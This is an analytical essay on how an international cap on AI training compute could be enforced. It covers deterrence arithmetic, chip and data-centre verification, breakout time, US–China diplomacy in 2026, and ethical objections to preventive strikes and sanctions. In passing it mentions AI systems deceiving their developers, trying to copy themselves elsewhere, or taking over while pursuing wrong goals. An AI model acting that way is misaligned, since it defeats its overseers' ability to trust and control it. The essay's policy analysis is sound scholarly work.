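Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but attribute it to governments avoiding treaties they could not enforce. Most treaties therefore require little that governments would not have done anyway. The paper compares this to a school board member whose district has cut its orchestras' rehearsals. She hears about as few mistakes at their concerts as at those in a rival district that made no cuts, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music.

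A treaty's depth of cooperation is the size of the change it requires. In one model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. Each gains if both comply, but gains more for a while if it cheats and the other does not. The only deterrent is that the other country will raise its own tariffs in response. The agreement holds if the benefits lost during that punishment outweigh the gain from cheating.

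As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut. Beyond a cut of about 37 per cent, even permanent punishment is too weak, because the model discounts each future period by 5 per cent, which makes losing cooperation forever equivalent to losing only about 19 undiscounted periods of it. The numbers depend on the model, but the reasoning applies wherever states gain by breaking a limit that others keep.

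The record of arms control partly supports Downs and his co-authors. The 1972 US–Soviet interim agreement largely froze missile launchers at existing numbers, and the 1979 SALT II treaty would have let total nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. But later treaties made deep cuts without penalties for violations. Downs and his co-authors reply that these came as the Soviet system was collapsing, when Moscow might have cut its forces anyway. That is plausible, but it makes their theory harder to test, because almost any deep treaty without penalties could be explained in a similar way.

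Trade gives them better evidence. Under the trade rules in force until 1995, an accused country could block both the ruling against it and the retaliation. When governments agreed to remove more trade barriers, they also created the World Trade Organization, where a ruling stands unless every member votes to reject it. The snapback in the Iran deal reverses the veto in much the same way.

Examples of deliberate cheating are also easy to find. The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s limited warships, and Japan broke its rules systematically and often in secret. The United States missed most of the violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about. Better transparency, the managerial school's preferred remedy, would have helped only if the United States had been willing to act on the violations it found.

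The cases above give some support to both schools. Taiwan's secret nuclear work, Syria's hidden weapons and Iraq's first false declaration were deliberate. Colombia failed to control coca largely because it lacked the capacity, and a lack of capacity also explains part of Iraq's trouble in the 1990s, when officials disobeyed orders to cooperate. But these cases all became known because somebody used or considered coercion, so deliberate violations are probably overrepresented among them.

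Scott and Stephan add, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, that too much outside enforcement may crowd out the parties' own reasons for keeping an agreement. Their evidence comes partly from studies of individuals making contracts, and governments facing a military rival may behave differently.

A treaty can also be shallow for one member and deep for another. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required little change from a state that had never wanted a bomb and a great deal from North Korea. Similarly, a cap on training compute would barely restrict most countries and would restrict the United States and China the most.

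## How much willingness an AI limit would need

The United States and China would lose the most from a cap on training compute, and nobody could enforce the cap without at least one of them. How willing the enforcers would have to be depends partly on the answers to the rest of the five questions, because good detection and heavy penalties can make up for some lack of willingness. A simple inequality shows how much they can make up for.

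### The deterrence condition

Suppose a government is deciding whether to start a forbidden training project. Six quantities matter, and each stands for what that government believes, whether or not it is right:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Chance that the enforcers detect the project in time |
| q | Chance that they act if they detect it |
| d | Chance that their action stops the project |
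| C | Punishment the violator suffers if they act |
| G | What the violator gains if the project succeeds |
| K | What the project costs |

If nobody interferes, cheating is worth G − K. With probability pq, the enforcers detect the project and act. The violator then suffers C, and with probability d it also loses G. On average, cheating is therefore worth G − K − pq(dG + C). Complying is worth zero on this scale, so cheating does not pay when

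pq(dG + C) ≥ G − K.

The left side is the weight of the threat, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

Suppose, for illustration, that G = 100, K = 20, p = 0.9, d = 0.8 and C = 50. The condition becomes 0.9 × q × 130 ≥ 80, so q must be at least 0.68. The violator has to think that the enforcers will probably act, but it does not have to be sure.

Without the punishment, the threat would not deter a violator even if the enforcers always acted. It would lower the violator's expected gain by only 0.9 × 80 = 72, leaving a 28 per cent chance of success. That chance is worth 28, which is more than the project's cost of 20. Critics of MAIM have similarly argued that a government loses no more by being sabotaged than by giving up.

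Poor detection has the same effect. If p falls to 0.5 and C stays at 50, the threat weighs at most 65, and even enforcers who were certain to act would have to raise the punishment to 80. A larger prize also makes deterrence harder. If G doubles to 200 in the original example, q has to reach 95 per cent.

### When the violator is afraid too

A government may fear its own project. Let r be the chance, in its view, that success leads to a catastrophe, and L the loss it would suffer. The value of success falls from G to (1 − r)G − rL. With L = 500, that is 100 − 600r:

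| Violator's estimate of r | Value of success | Required q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 68% |
| 5% | 70 | 52% |
| 10% | 40 | 27% |
| 13.3% or more | 20 or less | No threat required |

Once r passes about 13 per cent, the project is not worth its cost even if nobody objects. Convincing a government that the danger is real can therefore replace a good deal of coercion.

However, fear holds a government back only if its own restraint would prevent the catastrophe. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), shows why with a model of two identical countries. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff A, and the other receives a smaller payoff B. Countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline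 while its rival accelerates has a chance x of being first, where x is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which represents the risk of disaster.

Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to the country's expected payoff, but accelerating also subtracts c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both went slowly. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game, where going slowly is stable as long as each expects the other to do it.

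Suppose A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2. The gain from accelerating is then 0.3 × 80 = 24. A shared loss of 15 leaves the countries in a prisoner's dilemma, while a shared loss of 30 puts them in a coordination game.

Even in the coordination game, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will do the same, because going slowly would lose the race without avoiding the shared danger. Governments that fear this danger may therefore need inspections more than military force. Abraham and colleagues find that when the countries choose repeatedly, cooperation is easier while AGI seems unlikely to arrive in the next round, provided that slower development brings greater benefits in the meantime. They assume that both governments see the same risks, but acknowledge that real governments may not.

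### What would make an enforcer act

The enforcer has its own estimate of r and its own loss L. By acting, it prevents an expected loss of d × r × L. It will act if this is more than the losses it expects from acting, including those from a possible wider war.

With d still at 0.8 and L at 500, acting prevents an expected loss of 400r. Suppose a strike on a weak state brings a loss of 5 and a 5 per cent chance of a war that brings a further loss of 100. The expected loss from acting is 10, so the enforcer acts if it puts r above 2.5 per cent. Now suppose acting against a nuclear-armed state brings a loss of 20 and a 20 per cent chance of a war that brings a further loss of 400. The expected loss is 100, so r has to be above 25 per cent. If that state has also spread out its data centres so that d falls to 0.5, the threshold rises to 40 per cent.

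The violator has to guess r, how frightened the enforcer is. If it thinks any value between zero and 50 per cent is equally likely, it will put q at 95 per cent if it is the weak state, 50 per cent if it is the nuclear-armed one and 20 per cent if it is the nuclear-armed one with scattered sites. Deterrence in the original example required a q of 68 per cent, so the same enforcer, with the same fears, would deter the weak state but not the other two.

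In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AGI would not make it safe to attack a well-prepared nuclear power, which can answer any threat on an important enough matter by raising the risk of nuclear war. If he is right, it would be hard to coerce the United States or China into keeping a limit, but a state would also gain less by breaking one, because winning the race to AGI still would not let it conquer its rivals. The smaller gain would discourage violations only if governments believed Fearon's argument, since leaders act on what they expect AI to do rather than on what it can do, as Karl Mueller points out in the same collection.

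### How likely detection is

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect forbidden data centres and training runs. Five need no permission from the suspected state: satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, electricity use, customs records and financial records. Three need access to data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The last two rely on chips that report their location or flag forbidden work. Enforcers could not count on a state outside the agreement to grant access.

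Most verification technology is not ready. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate that the great majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research. They think physical inspections can often substitute for these methods, and they prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) suggests that sites become hard for outsiders to detect below about 10,000 H100 chips. A site with 10,000 chips draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment looks out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. One classifier for satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The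 10,000-chip threshold comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

A state that actively hides its chips is harder to catch. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though a site at the upper end would be hard to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could hide one under the sea. Sales records help, since the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million untraced, which is still enough for several frontier training runs.

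In the illustrative example, p was 0.9. That seems reasonable for a run on 100,000 chips in a country that admits inspectors, but too high for a run on 10,000 chips in a country that does not admit them.

### How the chance of detection falls

Better algorithms will make violations harder to detect. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100s to train today. Barnett cites a range of threefold to sixtyfold improvement in algorithms each year. At the threefold rate, a run of the same length would need only 10,000 H100s after about two years, and the cluster would fit in a shipping container after about six. At the sixtyfold rate, those times would be under seven months and about twenty months.

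The problem gets worse as hardware spreads. Barnett worries about smuggling, growing legal sales to smaller countries, and governments that stockpile chips before a ban or refuse to let anyone count those in military data centres. Developers are also learning to train one model across many sites, which could let a violator combine clusters that are each small enough to escape monitoring. Barnett suggests tracking existing chips now, putting tamper-resistant location reporting in new ones, and renting computing power to small buyers instead of selling them hardware.

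Barnett lists fifteen developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI and judges how reversible each one is. Better algorithms and the creation of dangerous models are almost impossible to undo, and recovering chips that have spread widely would be difficult, but a lack of willingness to enforce is reversible. Governments that wait until they are frightened may therefore become willing to act only after they can no longer detect what they should stop. Barnett adds that nobody knows where the point of no return is.

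### How much time the enforcers would have

Breakout time depends on whether the violator already has a suitable site. If a state has to build one first, enforcers have at least about four months, which is how long the fastest builder has needed. For a gigawatt-scale site, the shortest planned time that Finke reports is twelve months. If the state secretly misuses an existing site, enforcers have only the length of the training run.

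The time a secret project would need to catch up also shrinks while a limit is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind, which agree to pause AI development for 36 months. If the follower secretly resumed at the start, it would take 12 months to catch up. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret project that began later would go faster. One that began after a year would need 8.6 months, and one that began after two years would need 5.7, although the visible gap between the countries had not changed. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months even at the start of the pause.

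As the time to respond gets shorter, the countries have to spend more on monitoring, until the agreement is no longer worth it to them. With Gan's assumed costs, this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months. A two-month delay in responding cuts it to 11 months. Plan A, a US–China deal proposed by the AI Futures Project, includes a five-year pause.

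Gan's agreement needs less detection than the example above. At the start, a 32 per cent chance of catching the follower is enough to deter it from advancing secretly. In Gan's units, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2, and getting caught 1.0. A 32 per cent chance of losing 1.5 offsets a 68 per cent chance of gaining 0.7. The requirement is low because cooperation is valuable in itself and because the leader would certainly respond, so q is effectively 1. These values are assumptions, and the timing depends on them.

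### Whether action would stop the project

Supply controls give the enforcers their best chance of stopping a project without force. Besides TSMC and ASML, they could pressure SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the only three companies that make the high-bandwidth memory frontier AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could halt production of new AI chips altogether if they had to, because so few factories are involved.

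But a halt would not affect chips that the violator already had. Enforcers could cut the power to chips at monitored sites if the host government allowed it. Otherwise they would have to resort to sabotage or strikes, which might only delay the project. For a state with a large stock of chips or its own factories, the example's value of 0.8 for d is probably too high.

### Would frightened leaders enforce a limit?

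The illustrative numbers support Barnett's claim that leaders who restrain their own AI industry out of fear would also enforce the limit on others, but only if the violator is weak. A government that believes its own restraint would prevent a catastrophe would give up its project if it put r above about 13 per cent, and would attack a weak violator if it put r above 2.5 per cent. The threshold for attacking a nuclear-armed violator is 25 or 40 per cent, so a government that put r at 20 per cent would hold back its own companies but would not risk nuclear war to stop a nuclear-armed rival.

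Self-restraint is still useful evidence, because the violator can infer from it that the enforcer's estimate is at least 13 per cent. If the violator then thinks any value between 13 and 50 per cent is equally likely, it will put the chance of an attack on a nuclear-armed state at 68 per cent, up from 50. That matches the required q, but only because of the numbers chosen here. If the sites are scattered, the chance rises only from 20 to 27 per cent, while the lower d raises the required q to 89 per cent.

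Leaders may also restrain AI for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. A government that limited AI to protect jobs would have no reason to bomb a foreign data centre, and might be glad if other countries took the risks.

The more a leader fears an AI race, the less credible its threat to restart one. In Gan's model, the leader responds to a violation by resuming AI development, not by attacking. One version of the model uses the much higher risks of the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather stay paused and let the follower advance, and the follower knows it. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research has made a race less deadly.

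This is a problem for Iklé's advice that enforcers should be ready to resume an arms race. Leaders who think the race is deadly need a different threat, such as cutting off chips or sabotaging the project. Barnett's claim is strongest for such threats, provided the target cannot retaliate too severely.

### Three kinds of target

The table applies the condition to three kinds of state, using the same G, K and L as before. The other values are rough guesses meant to show how the cases differ. The last column gives the value of r at which the state would comply, which is about 13 per cent if nobody threatens it.

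| Target | p | q | d | C | Weight of threat (80 required) | Own fear required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small state outside the agreement | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 60 | 108 | None |
| Middle power with a patron | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 40 | 39 | 9% |
| United States or China | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 50 | 20 | 11% |

A small state would have to import its chips, so suppliers could notice a large order and refuse it. The state could also do little to retaliate. Enforcers would therefore not need extraordinary resolve to stop it, as long as a dangerous project still took thousands of chips. If training became as cheap as growing coca, p would fall so far that the threat would no longer work.

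A middle power might have more trained engineers, some chips of its own and a powerful patron. The patron could veto UN penalties. It could also sell the violator chips or let it rent computing power, which would make it harder to detect the violation and to cut off the violator's supply. The enforcers' best option might be to win over the patron. If the United States and China both supported the limit, few states would have anyone to protect them.

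Threats barely help against the United States or China, lowering the fear required for compliance from 13 per cent to 11 in the table. Most of the restraint would have to come from each government's own view of the danger and its confidence that the other was complying.

A great power might also leave the agreement openly. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's authors, argues that the deal breaking down seems a bigger risk than secret projects. Detection would then be certain, but raising p to 1 in the original example lowers the required q only from 68 to 62 per cent. The post proposes preparing for a breakdown so that each side could destroy the other's computing power.

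### Willingness at the end of 2026

The US and China would have to lead, and they are talking about AI, but neither has offered to accept a limit. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without defining it. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

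The most specific result concerned military AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By late November, neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement would not restrict AI training even if both sides kept to it.

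Xi's words are closer to supporting a limit than Trump's, but calling for human control does not commit China to letting inspectors count its chips. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that any government would find such inspections hard to accept, because military and civilian AI are so similar that inspectors checking one would learn secrets about the other. Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive verification today, but might if they saw it as the only way to avoid a race to catastrophe, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons.

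Some American politicians want to go much further. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, which would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Passing it would be the kind of self-restraint Barnett's argument starts from. The bill has not become law, and Trump's position in Shenzhen makes him unlikely to sign it.

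Public opinion is probably more favourable. Finke cites surveys that make support for limits plausible in the United States and Britain, and notes that there is little data for most other countries. But supporting a limit is much easier than supporting a war to enforce it. American voters became angry about the war with Iran when fuel prices rose, and a conflict with China would hurt them far more.

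On this evidence, the United States and China are far from willing to use force against each other over an AI limit. They are more willing to use trade measures, but so far the United States has used chip controls to stay ahead. It tightened them again just before the Shenzhen meeting.

### What assurance and shared benefits can replace

Punishment deters only if complying avoids it. Suppose a state that appears to be complying may still be punished, with probability a, because of a false accusation or another dispute. The punishment it can avoid by complying then shrinks from C to (1 − a)C. In the original example, if a is one half, the required q rises from 68 to 85 per cent. If the punishment is certain either way, as South Africa's leaders believed about sanctions in the 1980s, no value of q is enough. Credible assurance that compliance won't be punished therefore reduces the resolve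 that enforcers need, and a treaty with clear conditions for lifting penalties could provide some of that assurance.

Benefits that enforcers can withdraw work like an extra penalty. If membership is worth 30 to a state and the state loses it by cheating, C rises from 50 to 80 and the required q falls to 56 per cent. Withdrawing a benefit is also easier than launching a strike, so a violator is more likely to believe the threat. Scher and colleagues propose letting members keep using existing AI, which many countries might value more than a small chance of building something better.

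Sharing the gains from AGI would reduce the temptation to race. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, if the country that comes second receives 60 instead of 20, the gain from accelerating falls from 24 to 12. If the shared cost is 15, the prisoner's dilemma then becomes a coordination game, and the countries can keep a slow pace if each can check on the other. Safety research could also help. Gan calculates that if both countries made a verified promise to do the same amount of it, the agreement would last about 25 months instead of 19.

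The design of the limit also affects how much willingness is needed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests choosing the kind of agreement in which the first country to defect gains the smallest advantage. A cap set well below the dangerous level would do this, because a country that cheated would still be far from that level when others noticed. However, a lower cap would also forbid more AI that is harmless.

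Promises to share future gains are harder to believe, because a country that became dominant through AI could break them with few consequences. Patell and Guest suggest looking for steps that would make it very difficult for a country to crush its rivals even if it later wanted to, but the strongest of these steps depend on technology that does not exist yet. Benefits provided while the limit is in force, such as access to monitored computing power, are easier to trust because each side can stop cooperating as soon as the other does.

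## Ethical objections to enforcing an AI limit by coercion

The deterrence condition includes only what the violator and the enforcers could gain or lose. Coercion would also harm people whom neither side consulted, such as night-shift workers in a bombed data centre or patients whose hospital cannot import medicine. Philosophers have argued for decades about such harms from war, sanctions and nuclear weapons. Most of their arguments also apply to AI, but some need changing because the disaster that enforcers fear might be an accident and might kill people in every country, including the one that caused it.

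### Attacking a state before it has harmed anyone

Michael Walzer, the American philosopher whose 1977 book *Just and Unjust Wars* shaped the modern debate, objects that preventive war kills people who have done nothing to lose their right to life. McMahan quotes him in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* as calling it "war upon soldiers who were themselves engaged in entirely legitimate (non-threatening) activities". On this view, people become liable to attack only through something they have done, and the target's soldiers have not yet done anything that would make them liable. The staff of a data centre, who are mostly civilians, would have an even stronger claim to protection.

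McMahan uses two invented cases to explore what can make somebody liable. In one, a five-year-old carries genes that make him more than 99 per cent likely to become a serial killer. McMahan thinks locking up the child would wrong him, even if public safety required it. In the other, a man knows that an illness will soon paralyse him, and finds a diary in which an enemy has planned to murder him once it does. The police do not believe him. McMahan thinks the man may kill his enemy in advance, because the enemy has already made himself responsible for the danger.

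McMahan accepts that preventive war can be just in principle. The clearest case is against a state whose earlier offence itself makes an unjust attack more likely. If Iraq had held banned weapons in 2003, it would have been breaking its ceasefire terms, which might have made it liable to attack. A state that signed an AI limit and secretly broke it would be in a similar position. If a state had never signed, it would have broken no promise, so the enforcers would have to show that the training itself wronged others.

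McMahan thinks preventive war is hardly ever justified in practice, since it would kill many people with little or no responsibility, including conscripts who have never heard of their government's plans. He makes a possible exception for Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, partly because he believes it caused no casualties, though it actually killed eleven people.

Luban, in *Preventive War* (2004), is more concerned with what would happen if a rule let every state attack whenever fighting now looked better than fighting later. India and Pakistan could each attack the other, and each would have a new reason to do so, because the rule would make it a legitimate target for the other. Luban fears that wars would become "too frequent and too routine". He allows an exception for attacks on rogue states, which he identifies by their militarism, an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on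 it, and a growing ability to threaten others. Only the threatened state may attack, and only to prevent physical harm, not economic loss.

This exception applies poorly to AI. Luban requires that the gravity of the threat "must arise from the intentions of the target state", since otherwise a country could become a target by emitting large amounts of greenhouse gas. A government that lost control of a system it had built to cure diseases would not have intended any harm.

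Supporters of enforcement can answer that the training run is itself the dangerous act. Police stop a drunk driver because he is endangering people now, whatever he intends and even if he has hit nobody. The comparison holds if an AI system could escape control during training or soon afterwards. If the danger is what a government might later choose to do with a finished system, Walzer's objection still applies.

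In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane would permit preventive force only under rules that hold governments to account. A state would first put its evidence to the UN Security Council and agree to let an impartial body review the attack afterwards. The attacker would face a penalty if that body found the attack unjustified, and the states that had opposed the attack would face one if it found that force had been needed. A state blocked in the Council could take its case to a coalition of democracies, which would have accountability rules of its own.

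*Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005) objects that Buchanan and Keohane never show how a state can be liable for aggression that others merely expect. This is a good objection, because a fair procedure can reduce mistakes without explaining why it is permissible to kill the particular people attacked. Lister (2011), in *Are Institutions and Empiricism Enough*, doubts that the procedure would prevent many mistakes, because states considering war would be reluctant to share all their intelligence and a group can reason as badly as an individual.

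Luban's fear of too many wars may also be exaggerated. Dipert (2006) reports game-theory simulations in which allowing preventive war did not lead to more wars than forbidding it. But the main worry is how frightened governments would interpret ambiguous evidence, which is hard to simulate. Lee, in *Preventive Intervention After 9/11*, argues that rules prevent wars best when they draw a bright line, and that a ban with exceptions leaves too much to biased judgement. A compute cap is a clearer line than a rival's intentions, though outsiders may still disagree about whether a secret training run has crossed it.

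### Certain deaths and an uncertain catastrophe

Force is proportionate only if the harm it prevents is great enough to justify the harm it does. Human extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people, so even a small chance of it can outweigh a large number of deaths.

Suppose a strike would kill 200 people, and the attacker thinks the training run has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction and the strike has a 50 per cent chance of preventing this. The strike would then save 41 million lives on average. If it also has a 1 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills 500 million people, it would cause about 5 million deaths on average, still only about an eighth of the number of lives it saves. But if the run's chance of causing extinction is only 0.1 per cent, the strike would save 4.1 million lives on average and do more harm than good. The expected deaths and lives saved are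 equal when the chance of extinction is about 0.12 per cent, and nobody can estimate the danger of a training run that precisely.

The same arithmetic can justify almost anything. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction would be worth 8,200 deaths. If extinction would also prevent 10 quadrillion future lives, a one-in-a-trillion chance of stopping it would be worth 10,000 deaths. A government could use such figures to defend assassinating researchers or bombing chip factories in neutral countries. Another government could use the same reasoning to defend attacking the enforcers if it believed that only advanced AI could save humanity from some other disaster.

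A small yearly risk can also look large if a government adds it up over many years. Luban calculates that a 10 per cent chance of attack each year becomes an 80 per cent chance in just over fifteen years. He refuses to call that attack imminent, because a low yearly chance suggests that the enemy does not currently intend to attack. He wants evidence about the enemy's history, policies and plans instead of a cumulative probability. For AI, the equivalent might be test results showing that a particular system deceives its developers or tries to copy itself elsewhere. A general forecast that AI will probably become dangerous would not be enough.

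Small risks shouldn't be ignored altogether. Aviation authorities ground whole fleets over a small chance of a crash, but grounding planes doesn't kill anyone. It seems reasonable to demand stronger evidence for more harmful responses. Lister points out that even "pinpoint" attacks nearly always kill civilians, and that we can be surer of those deaths than we are ever likely to be that a preventive war is necessary. The missile that hit the school in Minab is a recent example.

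Lee thinks preventive wars are usually disproportionate because the danger lies in the target's leaders, and the attacker has to overthrow them to remove it. An attack on a data centre could be smaller because it would aim at the chips, not the government. But a determined government would buy more chips, and the attacker would have to keep striking.

An attack could also cause the kind of disaster it was meant to prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race to build advanced AI, alongside a takeover by AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. They define a catastrophic risk as the chance of at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Enforcers who count the potential deaths from uncontrolled AI therefore have to count the potential deaths from war in the same way.

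### Sanctions and people who did not choose the policy

In a 1999 article, *A Peaceful, Silent, Deadly Remedy*, the philosopher Joy Gordon compared broad economic sanctions to a siege. A besieging army starves a city until its rulers surrender, and the weakest people suffer first. An embargo can do the same to a whole country, and its rulers may shift the hardship onto ordinary people, as Saddam Hussein's government did in Iraq.

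The usual defence relies on the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits harm that a person foresees but does not intend. Gordon rejects this defence for broad sanctions because they pressure a government by hurting its economy and the people who depend on it. The hardship is therefore the means by which the sanctions work.

In *The Alternatives to War* (2018), James Pattison argues that critics of sanctions should compare them with the other realistic options, including war and doing nothing, and that sanctions can sometimes be the best option even though they harm innocent people. This is convincing when those are the only options. But being better than war does not justify broad sanctions if narrower ones would also work. The comparison also assumes that sanctions replace war, but Iraq was invaded and Iran was bombed after years of sanctions.

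An embargo on AI chips is much easier to defend than an embargo on trade in general. It obstructs the AI project directly, so nobody has to suffer for it to work, and companies have no general duty to sell their most advanced products to everyone. The embargo could still hurt hospitals or weather services that need the same chips, but enforcers could reduce this harm by letting these users rent computing power at monitored sites.

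Successful sanctions have tended to be the heavier ones, so the sanctions that would change a government's mind may be ones that enforcers cannot morally defend. If the violator already had enough chips, a chip embargo would come too late, and enforcers would be left with the broad economic pressure that Gordon condemns.

### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka considered a leader who can probably prevent a nuclear attack, but only by sincerely intending to retaliate. Retaliation would be wrong because it would kill millions of innocent people and would not save the victims of the first attack. Many people believe that it is wrong to intend to do something wrong. If they are right, it is wrong for the leader to make the threat, even though it would probably prevent both the attack and the retaliation.

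Kavka concluded that this principle fails in such cases. Forming the intention to retaliate may itself prevent the attack, which can make it right to intend an act that would be wrong to carry out. Two more paradoxes follow. A rational and morally good leader could not form the intention, knowing there would be conclusive reasons not to carry it out when the time came. So it could be right for a good leader to try to become a worse person, who would be willing to retaliate.

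Governments can reach the same result more practically by making the response automatic or giving control of it to officers who will not hesitate, much as Schelling's army burns the bridge behind it so that it cannot retreat. But this also removes the person who might notice a false alarm.

Most threats used to enforce an AI limit avoid Kavka's paradox, because carrying them out would still do some good. If a forbidden training run begins despite the threat, sabotage or a strike may stop it. The paradox applies when the model is finished and carrying out the threat would only punish, or when a strike could start a war worse than the danger it removes. In the example above, a strike does more harm than good if the run has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing extinction. A threat to strike might nonetheless prevent the run without killing anyone.

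Kavka's reasoning could permit that threat if it were very likely to work and the harm at stake were large enough. Fabre (2024), in *Military Intervention in Interstate Armed Conflicts*, notes that a threat can be wrong because of its effects, for instance if it makes an accidental war too likely. Fabre also finds that deterrence justifies force in relatively few cases, and stresses that deterrence sometimes fails and that leaders have to decide under great uncertainty. If a threat works 95 per cent of the time, leaders still face a one-in-twenty chance of having to either do something wrong or back down in public.

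Leaders could try to avoid the problem by bluffing, but democracies find it hard to keep a bluff secret. Leaders would also need to prepare real forces to make the bluff believable, which creates some of the same risk of accidental war.

### Leading AI states policing the rest

States without nuclear weapons have long complained that the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep weapons it forbids to its other members, and that those five have not disarmed as agreed. India never joined the treaty. After it tested nuclear weapons in 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, defended the tests in an essay, *Against Nuclear Apartheid*.

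An AI limit could provoke the same resentment. The complaint rests on the assumption that a rule is fair only if its enforcers also obey it and the people it binds have some say in it. MIRI's November 2025 draft does not meet the second condition, since at first only the United States and China would have a vote. Both also have very capable AI already, while many poorer countries would give up medicines or economic growth that they have not yet enjoyed.

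O'Connell (2025) describes a similar grievance about the use of force. O'Connell argues that since the end of the Cold War, the United States and its allies have promoted an order that lets them fight with only a thin legal justification, and that the Global South regards this as a blatant double standard. Some people would defend a double standard by comparing the United States to a sheriff, who may use force that other citizens may not because it protects everybody. Luban does not rule out this defense in principle, but thinks nobody has argued for it well enough to justify a separate rule for one country.

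A better reply is that a compute cap, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, need not create two classes of members. It can set the same ceiling for everyone, and it would restrict the leading states most. American chip controls, by contrast, leave American companies free to train whatever they like. Even under an equal ceiling, though, the countries with the best models when the cap took effect could keep their lead.

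A state that is treated unfairly has a claim to a vote, to compensation or to a share of the benefits, but it is not entitled to endanger people in other countries, most of whom had no part in writing the rules either. The complaint of unfairness is stronger if the cap is set far below any plausible danger, because poorer countries would then lose real benefits for very little safety.

### Enforcers as judges in their own cause

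An attacker usually decides for itself whether its evidence is good enough, and it may have other reasons to attack. The self-defence report that Article 51 of the UN Charter requires is a weak check. *The Preventive Use of Force* points out that the state writes the report itself, the Charter sets no standard for it, and a poor report has no consequences. The United States sent such a report after the attack on Iran in 2026. Finucane (2026), a former State Department lawyer, finds in *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* that it identified no legal basis for the war.

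*If I Had a Rocket Launcher*, a law review article, argues that the law of self-defence has become more permissive as the interests of the strongest states have changed. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, which campaigns against mass atrocities, thinks the United States and Israel attacked Iran when they did because Iran was relatively weak. If enforcers of an AI limit behaved the same way, they would strike weak countries and leave dangerous projects in powerful ones alone.

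Lee describes two ways one preventive attack can lead to others. It sets a precedent, so the next attacker expects less condemnation, and it gives that attacker an excuse. For example, a leading AI state could bomb a competitor's data centres, claim it did so for safety, and cite an earlier strike that really was about safety.

Honest enforcers will also make mistakes, and these become more likely when many governments can each act alone. Suppose ten governments each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the same harmless project must be destroyed. If their errors are independent, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them attacks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues called this problem the unilateralist's curse. Article XII of the draft treaty has this problem because it lets any party act on its own judgement, although it limits what an attacker may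 do.

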